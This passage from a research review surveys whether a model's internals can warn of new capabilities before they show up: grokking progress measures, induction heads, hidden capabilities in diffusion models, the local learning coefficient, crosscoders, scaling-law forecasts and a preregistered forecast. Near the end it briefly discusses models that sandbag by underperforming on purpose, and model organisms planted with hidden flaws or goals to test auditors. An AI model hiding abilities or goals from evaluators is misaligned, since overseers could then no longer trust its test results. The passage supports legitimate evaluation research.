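The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours, and turns one position by the other. It does this at several speeds at once. For each speed k, the first layer converts a into the pair cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The middle layers then combine the pairs using two identities from school trigonometry:

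cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

The last layer uses the results to give every possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of one wave per speed:

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so every wave in the sum peaks at c = a + b mod 113. A single wave would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. This network used five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and no wrong answer is near the peak of all five. If each wave had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

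Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network's performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted everything else. These tests provide causal evidence of a kind researchers rarely have for larger models.

They then used the deletions to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually during training while test performance appears to jump. Both start from a checkpoint's scores on all 12,769 questions, which a Fourier transform breaks down into waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, the researchers keep only a constant term and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, then compute the loss. This measures how well the network would do if it relied only on rotation. For the excluded loss, they delete only those waves and compute the loss on the training questions. This measures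 how well the network could answer those questions from memory, without rotation.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The network was moving from memory to rotation on questions it already answered correctly. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the rotation mechanism was already in place. In that last phase, weight decay removed the memorised answers, since rotation produced the same answers with smaller weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result, describes the memorised solution as noise that had been hampering the general one.

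Anyone plotting the restricted loss would therefore have had about 8,000 epochs' notice. No other experiment supports early warning as well, and later work has strengthened the explanation behind it. Barez and colleagues describe an account in which grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that is more efficient under weight decay. The account correctly predicted two new effects, which is a better reason to trust it than a fit to old curves would be. One of these effects is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising.

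But grokking needs special conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that it occurred only with limited data and some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. Their network grokked five-digit addition when trained on only 700 examples, but when they gave it fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that researchers have produced grokking on other types of data only by starting training with greatly inflated weights.

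The long advance warning seems to depend on memorisation. The network had memorised the answers to its training questions, and remnants of that memorisation spoiled its answers to other questions, so the rotation mechanism had no visible effect for thousands of epochs. A working mechanism is less likely to stay hidden this way in a model that sees mostly new text. Such a model can still learn abruptly. The five-digit network, trained on unlimited fresh examples, learned the digits of the answer one at a time, each with its own sharp drop in loss. Large models may well also gain skills suddenly, but with much less warning from earlier internal changes.

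### Hidden progress on parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found gradual progress under a flat curve. They ruled out memorisation by giving the network new examples at every step. Each example was a string of n entries, each either +1 or −1, and the correct label was the product of k of them. The network was not told which k positions mattered. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. The problem is hard because a learner that has found two of the three positions still does no better than guessing.

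Nearly all the networks made no apparent progress for a long time and then improved rapidly. Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to reject the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right positions by luck. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. A wider network would also give a random search more chances to succeed, yet beyond a certain width the extra size stopped helping.

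What happens instead is that each training step pushes the weights on the relevant positions slightly differently from the others. The push is tiny but consistent, so it adds up. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed mathematically, the growth of each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1. If all of them have the same value v, then

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

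For k = 3 and a starting value of 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight has only doubled at t = 0.5, but it reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Accuracy barely improves until the relevant weights stand out from the irrelevant ones, so it appears to jump even though the weights grow continuously. For long strings, the network's error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all of training.

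Barak and colleagues also tried a progress measure that anyone could compute without knowing the right positions. It is simply the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ = max |wₜ − w₀|

This grew during the flat period, and it looked different in a network training on noise, where there was nothing to learn. The comparison matters because a warning sign is useless if it also appears when no new skill follows. However, ρ shows only that the network is learning something, which was enough here because the network had only one thing to learn.

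The flat period also depended on the network. In two of the fifteen standard set-ups, both using an unusual activation function, error fell steadily from the start. Whether a skill arrives suddenly therefore depends partly on the model, which makes it harder to apply a warning sign from one architecture to another.

### Induction heads

Language models provided a more realistic test of the early-warning idea. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They studied induction heads, a mechanism built from attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. If a text mentions "Marta Lindqvist" and, a page later, "Marta" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Marta", looks at the token that came next, and makes the model more likely to continue with "Lindqvist".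 More generally, it completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies some information about each token into the next one. The second can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token. A model with only one layer can't do this, because the second head has to use the output of the first.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, how much a model benefits from the text it has already read, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The difference appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed about constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve of every model with more than one layer.

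The evidence that the heads caused the improvement is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues could analyze the mechanism and delete individual heads, and they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal. For small models that also have MLP layers (the other main component of a transformer), they rate the evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning as strong and causal, but the evidence that they account for most of it as only medium. For large models, their evidence that the heads account for most of it is correlational. When they altered the architecture so that the bump came at a different point in training, the heads and the in-context learning moved with it. That makes coincidence unlikely, although a third factor could still drive both.

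Whatever the cause, the heads appeared at the same time as the skill, so watching for them would have given no advance warning. Nanda and colleagues offer a reason to expect this from any mechanism with several parts. Each part does little without the others, so training improves them all slowly at first, then faster and faster as they begin to work together.

More recent studies have looked for gradual change beneath the abrupt one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a toy version of the problem to 19 numbers. Three of them make up the induction head, and their growth drove the drop in loss. When only those three could change, training followed much the same course, slightly faster. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a small model on a harder in-context task and found several phases, each with its own circuit, so the single transition may be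 specific to simple copying.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated just before the transition, and masking 95% of the examples in the critical window didn't stop the heads from developing. The study concludes that the heads form through steady accumulation, which ends in a sudden transition once the model has seen enough tokens. If so, a developer could roughly forecast the transition in a new run by counting tokens, at least for a mechanism it already knows. But the researchers could trace the examples only because they knew which heads to trace. Knowing when the transition happens may also reveal little about the finished model, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found no simple relation between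 when the heads emerge and the model's final loss.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model can also have an ability for some time before anyone brings it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained small image-generating diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model has to treat colour and size as separate properties that it can recombine. At first the models produced something close to one of the training classes.

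With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs learned to draw small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the saved checkpoints. They steered the model with its internal component for a concept such as "blue", and they asked for a more extreme colour than they wanted, which they called overprompting. Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in every run.

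They explain the 2,000-step gap as the time the model needs to connect its input to an ability it already has. To check this, they put the part of the finished model that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training as the other methods.

A model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without any pictures of women in hats failed to produce them on request throughout its run of 2 million steps. Steering got it to produce them, and accuracy under steering rose clearly at around 500,000 steps. Anyone testing the model with prompts alone would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

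These results are good support for using a model's internals to check whether a test has understated what the model can do. They are less helpful for forecasting. No method produced small blue circles before step 6,000, and then the ability appeared suddenly inside the model. Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where the internal mechanism grows gradually. Steering detected the ability earlier than ordinary prompts did, but the researchers had no sign that it was about to form.

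Overprompting, a black-box method, also worked as early as steering, so in this experiment a more inventive prompt was as effective as intervening on the model's internals. That may not hold for a language model that is sandbagging, because the obstacle is the model's disposition and a more emphatic request might change nothing. Park and colleagues did not study sandbagging, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from simple synthetic images.

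### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides a measure of how freely a network's weights can change without making its predictions worse. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced this measure for neural networks. Using it requires no knowledge of any mechanism inside the network.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, at weights w*. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and call the volume of that region V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

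V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that supplies a smaller correction. A low λ means the region shrinks slowly, so the weights can change in many ways without changing the loss.

Suppose a model has two weights. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε, its area is πε, and λ is 1. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Each weight that adds a squared term like these to the excess loss adds ½ to λ. For ordinary statistical models, λ is therefore half the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes, and there is little point in calculating it. In a neural network, many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect, so λ also depends on what the network has learned. A rise in λ during training suggests that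 the network has become more complex, and a fall suggests that it has found a simpler solution.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead sample random weights near w*, favouring those with low loss, and see how much worse they are on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the estimate as

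λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In the two-weight examples this gives 1 and ½, as it should. A further setting, γ, keeps the samples close to w*. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the samples have to spread far enough to cover the minimum but not so far that they reach neighbouring ones. The estimate therefore depends partly on how well the researchers tune the sampling. It also rests on a definition that applies at a minimum, where a model in the middle of training usually isn't.

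Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied the coefficient to whole training runs in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They studied small language models and transformers that learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. They used the coefficient's curve to divide training into stages and repeated this on additional runs. They then used separate measurements of behaviour and internal structure to find out how the model developed in each stage.

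The coefficient λ can reveal that a model is reorganising without anyone having to guess in advance what it is learning, which is an advantage over restricted loss. But a change in λ looks the same whether the model has learned a rule of punctuation or a step in making a toxin. Researchers have since developed refined versions of the coefficient that follow individual attention heads. These narrow down where the change is, but somebody still has to work out what the head does.

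### What an observer could have computed in advance

In most of these experiments, the people who found the early sign already knew how the story ended. Some of their measures called for far more of that knowledge than others:

| Quantity | What an observer has to know already | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | The five frequencies in the finished network | From epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped |
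| How far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies (Nanda and colleagues) | That the network will use waves | Sharply, as the test loss dropped |
| Sum of squared weights (Nanda and colleagues) | Nothing | Gradually from epoch 1,400, then sharply as the test loss dropped |
| Largest change in a weight (Barak and colleagues) | Nothing | Gradually, during the flat period |
| Response to steering (Park and colleagues) | Which concept to add | About 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts worked |

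The first three rows come from the same training run and rely on progressively less hindsight. An observer at epoch 5,000 could not have computed the restricted loss, because Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the finished network. Frequencies from an earlier run wouldn't have helped. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, networks trained with dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training) settled on six, five and seven frequencies, and no frequency was common to all three. An observer who knew only that waves would matter could have measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, but that concentration rose sharply only when test performance did. Anyone could have computed the sum of squared weights, and it did move early. However, it falls whenever weight decay shrinks the weights faster than the rest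 of training enlarges them, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work showing that the size of the weights alone cannot explain grokking.

Supporters of early warning can reply that researchers have since found measures that don't depend on a finished circuit and still change early enough to give warning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on parities, modular addition and related problems without any analysis of the particular task, but that are harder to interpret. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) bases one of its forecasts on how much test accuracy varies when random parts of the network are switched off. The most specific claim concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from the path that training is following. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via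 Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes an earlier finding that, in modular arithmetic, this curvature grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. It extends the work to two language-like tasks, one of which is translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

This answers the complaint about hindsight fairly well for small networks, but it doesn't solve the problem for a large one, because each of these networks was learning a single task. If the curvature rises in a network trained only on modular addition, researchers know which skill is about to appear. A frontier model learns many things in the same run, and if the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues is even roughly right, it acquires some of them abruptly throughout training. A measure taken over the whole network would either average out these changes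 or trigger constant warnings.

Researchers could tie the measure to one skill by computing it only on examples of that skill. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), for example, defines its own restricted and excluded losses for a task in which the correct answers form a checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid, and separates the network's outputs into a part that follows the checkerboard and a remainder. This requires no knowledge of the circuit, but the rule for correct answers must be expressible as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, so evaluators would be left with something like the probability the model gives to correct answers, which is worth tracking but is a behavioural measure.

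A better reply, I think many researchers would say, is that what we learn from one model in hindsight can help us anticipate changes in the next. The work of Olsson and colleagues is a good precedent. From their understanding of induction heads in two-layer models, they derived a simple test, using repeated sequences of random tokens, that they could run on any transformer at any checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues find it relatively plausible that a full understanding of small models could guide measures for parts of larger ones.

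The approach works best when every model learns the same mechanism, which even simple tasks don't guarantee. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, the "Clock" and the "Pizza", so a measure designed for one could give the wrong result for a network that uses the other. For an ability that no earlier model has shown, the approach would also work only if a small model trained directly on the task learned the same mechanism as the large one.

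Timing is a separate problem. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general theory of when a transition will happen, so even a correct measure would show that a mechanism was forming but not how long it would take. The lead times are also short compared with what a scaling policy may require. In Park and colleagues' experiment, steering began to work after about three-quarters of the training that ordinary prompts needed. If the same proportion held for an ability that surfaced at the end of a four-month training run, the developer would have one month's notice. The hypothetical developer whose security takes nine months to install would have to pause the run to make use of that month.

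## Language models studied across training checkpoints

Internal signs of a new skill appeared furthest in advance in small networks that each learned a single task. Outside researchers can follow a language model's training only through the checkpoints its developer saved. The few teams that have done this closely worked mostly on models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. They found internal signs that appeared at the same time as a skill or slightly before it, a much shorter lead than in grokking.

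### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the clearest cases of internal structure appearing before the related behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a twelve-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, with three random seeds and followed it to step 300,000. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as the link between "old" and "dog" in "the old dog slept". To measure this structure, they used the attention weights to diagram each sentence and checked the diagrams against linguists' annotations of 1,000 newspaper documents. To measure behaviour, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence and guessing scores 50%.

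In every run, the attention score spiked before the BLiMP score began to rise sharply. Both happened during one steep drop in the loss, between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. The spike therefore came at most about 10,000 steps before the rise, in a run planned for a million steps.

An observer would have had less notice than that. Chen and colleagues date each event by finding where a curve f bends upwards most sharply, which is the step t that maximises

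[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula uses the value at t + Δ, so nobody can apply it until Δ steps after the bend. In their worked example Δ is 5,000, and at least half of the lead has passed by then. An observer also can't know during a run whether a sharper bend will follow.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the structure matters by adding a penalty to the training loss that discouraged attention between grammatically linked words. The spike did not appear, and after 100,000 steps these models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the structure contributes to the skill. But 67% is still well above chance, so a model can learn a fair amount of grammar some other way, and a developer watching only for this structure would miss it. Ordinary runs with more of the structure were not better at grammar either, so the attention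 score could roughly predict when the skill would appear but was of little use for predicting how strong it would be.

### Circuits across training and scale

The best reply to the complaint about hindsight was that knowledge of one model can help with the next. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this claim on the Pythia models, which each have 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. The study used four simple tasks to measure behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and trace circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. In one task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coffee to" with "Ana".

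The heads that copy the right name into the answer appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and immediately afterward the models could name a later year than one in the prompt. Pythia's checkpoints at this stage of training are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If heads form less than that far ahead of the related ability, both changes could fall between the same two checkpoints.

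Individual attention heads did not always keep the same role during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over the task. The overall method for choosing the name stayed much the same through the rest of training and was similar in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest model lacked one type of head that the others used. A warning tied to a particular head would therefore become outdated, but a test developed on a small model to identify what any head is doing could plausibly work on a larger one.

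Tigges and colleagues also found that models of different sizes mostly learned each task after a similar number of tokens. This is encouraging for forecasters, but it weakens the case for examining a model's internals, because a developer could train a small model on the same data and note when the skill appears. Token counts are also less reliable than this result suggests, because Baherwani and colleagues found that some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence while others of the same size did. Forecasting from a small model's internals or its behavior requires a skill that small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks for that reason, and they think it very possible that harder tasks would show different trends.

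Another limit of circuit analysis as a source of warnings is that it can confirm a mechanism has formed but is badly suited to detecting one that is still forming. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that reproduced at least 80% of a model's performance on the task. When a model can't yet do the task, there is almost no performance to reproduce, and they say that circuits from such checkpoints are generally not meaningful.

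### Crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need a task, but they are hard to apply across training checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* reports that, for Pythia-160M, a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed to reconstruct activations from early ones. Training 32 separate dictionaries fixed this, but feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection with feature 500 in the next. Researchers can try to match the features afterwards, and the forum post *sparse features through time* reports doing so successfully for Pythia-70M.

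A crosscoder avoids the pairing by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. If h_t is the activation at checkpoint t on some piece of text, then

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

All checkpoints share the same list of feature strengths, f. Each checkpoint t has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ. The terms b and cₜ are constants, and σ sets weak features to zero. The i-th column of Dₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training penalises long columns, so a column shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. Plotting a column's length across checkpoints shows roughly when the feature appeared.

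In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Most features absent at the start began to form around step 1,000. Some grew gradually and others appeared abruptly. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

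Around step 1,000, the directions of most features rotated by nearly 90 degrees, so a probe trained before that point would have been almost useless after it. The directions changed more slowly later in training.

When a change appears to happen also depends on what researchers measure. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that features responding to a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues saw the corresponding induction heads in most Pythia models from about step 1,000. These dates for when Pythia learned to copy differ by at least a factor of ten, but they can both be right, because a few heads could make simple copying possible long before the model has many features that use it.

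Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They picked four checkpoints per model and compared them two or three at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's grammar at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total across checkpoints. One Pythia feature, which responds to nouns derived from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.18 at 4 billion and 0.82 at 286 billion.

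Pythia's accuracy on grammar rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but new grammatical features kept appearing. This makes it harder to use new features as a warning sign, because many of them would not be followed by a visible change in what the model can do.

| Study | Models | Checkpoints | Internal measure | Timing relative to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
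| Chen and colleagues | BERT-Base, three runs | Up to step 300,000 | Match between attention and grammar | Shortly before |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 154 | Heads with known roles | Just before or at the same time |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion | 32 | Length of feature directions | No lead time measured |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Three models of about 1 billion | 4 per model | Effect of removing features | During the rise in accuracy and long after it |

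Neither crosscoder study was designed to give early warning of a new skill. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints partly because accuracy had jumped there. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their contribution averaged over all the checkpoints, including the late ones. On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", they found that features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrase in between. The plural features look like an early sign of subject-verb agreement only in hindsight, because a model has many uses for plural nouns and nothing in the crosscoder indicated which one it would learn.

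Work from 2026 has done more to describe how features develop during training than to predict it. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and found a small early group to which later features attached. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one belonged to the resulting hierarchy. Researchers can identify the early group only by observing which later features attach to it.

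*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports a result closer to an early warning. It used a test fixed in advance to examine a model that reuses its layers to reason in several steps. When the model answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly, an internal signal related to the content of the questions had reached 93.25, above a control reading of 88.5 and a preset limit of 89.5. The paper interprets this result narrowly, which is sensible because the signal exceeded the limit by 3.75 points at one moment of one training run. The result suggests that some of the relevant information was available before the model could use it, but does not indicate when the skill would appear.

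### Forecasts from scores alone

Developers have other ways to anticipate a skill, so an internal warning is worth the effort only if it adds to them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*) tested whether models that are still guessing on a task can be used to predict that the next generation will do better. They used the method mentioned earlier, training small models directly on the task, and fitted a curve for how the amount of this training data shifts the point where the ability appears. The curve's value at zero extra data is the point where ordinary models should acquire the skill.

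Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger open models had already succeeded. In some cases, its predictions were accurate for models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a developer trains each new generation with ten times the compute of the last, the forecast would cover only about 60% of the distance to the next model on a logarithmic scale. To forecast a dangerous skill, the developer would also have to collect training examples of it and teach it to a small model.

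Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a method that needs no training at all. It takes the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks and compresses them into a few numbers per model, which together act as a summary of its general ability, s. It then predicts the score on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

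score ≈ σ(β·s + α)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β and α come from models with known scores on the harder task. The method assumes that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into s. Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow such curves, and that simpler benchmarks predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these laws predict more accurately than laws that use compute or parameter counts.

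The newer method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) is better than observational scaling laws at filling gaps in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is 76.7% empty. According to the paper, though, observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting a stronger model's performance from weaker models alone, which is the case that matters for a capability threshold.

Curves like these are hard to fit when every existing model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions until small models start to succeed. It fits accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of hinting, then sets the hinting to zero to predict how larger models will do without help. An older approach, PassUntil, measures very low success rates precisely, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its developers tested it only on models of up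 to 2.4 billion parameters. Forecasts of loss extend further, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work that predicts loss on one dataset from loss on another at up to about twenty times the training compute. A developer still has to predict a particular skill from the loss, and smooth curves have failed at that step before.

Some studies also cover frontier models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fitted S-shaped limits to closed models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that a more flexible curve gave largely the same result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. They predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench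 Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

That prediction was dated and checkable, and it gave almost a year's notice, enough to cover the nine months the hypothetical developer needs for its security work. However, it concerned a test on which models already had a track record. These methods are least reliable for skills that no model has shown, which is also where supporters of interpretability most want it to help.

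### A forecast registered in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) avoided hindsight by writing down a rule in advance, running new models, and scoring the predictions once.

Howe used the formation of the first of the two attention heads involved in induction to predict when the whole mechanism would work. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, which was about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs in which this head formed earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

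A rule using only the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median of 50 steps' notice. Small early improvements in copying had no useful relation to timing. The regression in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted to 35 models, uses the training set-up, but not model size, to predict when the heads form. It does no better here because it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings. In this experiment, examining the models' internals gave an advantage over these simpler methods.

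The advantage is modest in absolute terms. All the runs acquired the skill within 1,750 steps of one another, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the actual step of acquisition in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language.

He also tried to make the rule fail. In his original language, the first head is useful only for induction. He built another language in which the head also helps with ordinary prediction, and blocked ten models from learning induction. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the internal one removed the false alarms. This suggests a good monitor would combine white-box and black-box evidence.

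The fixed interval failed as well. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between the sign and the skill more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that a ratio held up better:

time of the skill ≈ 1.19 × time of the internal sign

He then tested this on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five fell within the predicted range. If the same ratio held for a skill that appeared on day 120 of a frontier training run, the developer would have about 19 days' notice.

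One of Howe's negative results concerns a warning sign that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. In his grokking experiments, the measure seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice of generalisation. In a registered follow-up, however, it raised false alarms on networks that never generalised, because it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training.

Howe worked alone on very small models and registered his predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party. But he also found the same order of events in public checkpoints from three model families. In OLMo-2, for instance, the first head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. The next public checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens, so the length of the gap is unknown.

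Howe does not claim that his method works for frontier models. Searches of the preprint literature have found no forecast of a frontier capability that was based on a model's internals and registered before the capability appeared. A limited search could have missed one, and developers may make such forecasts without publishing them. Until a published forecast succeeds, the case for advance warning at the frontier depends on extrapolating from much smaller models.

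### Following a frontier run

Storing the checkpoints is probably the easiest part. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, and 154 copies would take up about 300 terabytes, which a large company can afford. But each copy is a complete set of weights that someone could steal, so the developer has to protect all of them as carefully as the finished model.

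The tools require more computation. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and each checkpoint needed its own encoder and decoder for activations with 768 entries. This required about 150 million weights per checkpoint, or 4.8 billion for all 32. The crosscoder was about 30 times larger than the model, though it covered only one layer. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to compare three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. They expect difficulties with comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters, but suggest that processing each checkpoint separately could help.

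Crosscoders also use later checkpoints that are unavailable during a training run, because they compute the feature strengths f from the activations at every checkpoint at once, including the last. A feature that is faint at step 1,000 gets its own place in the dictionary partly because it is strong at step 100,000. A developer following a live run would have to retrain the crosscoder as new checkpoints arrived, and might not yet be able to distinguish a feature that was only starting to form from reconstruction error.

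Even with a perfect crosscoder, the developer would have to choose which features to watch from tens of thousands, many of which form at about the same time. Howe could choose because earlier researchers had worked out the mechanism behind induction. He says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. He also tested for false alarms by training models that could never learn the skill, but a frontier developer usually has only one training run and nothing to compare it with.

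Fine-tuning might provide some of the missing knowledge. Researchers could teach a small model the skill early, as Snell and colleagues did, examine its internals to find what forms first, and look for the same thing during the large model's training. This works only if both models use the same mechanism, which researchers could test with few resources on skills that today's open models already have.

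## Tests on models with planted capabilities and goals

A white-box test can be useful before release without forecasting anything, because it could show that a finished model has an ability or goal that behavioural tests missed. It is hard to tell from real models whether today's tools can do this, because nobody knows for certain what hidden abilities or goals those models have. If only a probe flags a model, the probe may have found something the other tests missed, or it may be wrong.

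Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models with flaws they planted themselves. They give one to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and compare the auditors' answers with the actual flaw. They can then measure a method's detection rate, which is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models it flags. Both rates matter because a method that flags every model has a perfect detection rate but can't tell flawed models from sound ones.

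False alarms matter more when the flaw is rare. Suppose one model in 20 underperforms on purpose, and a method catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190, so only about 17% of its alarms are correct.

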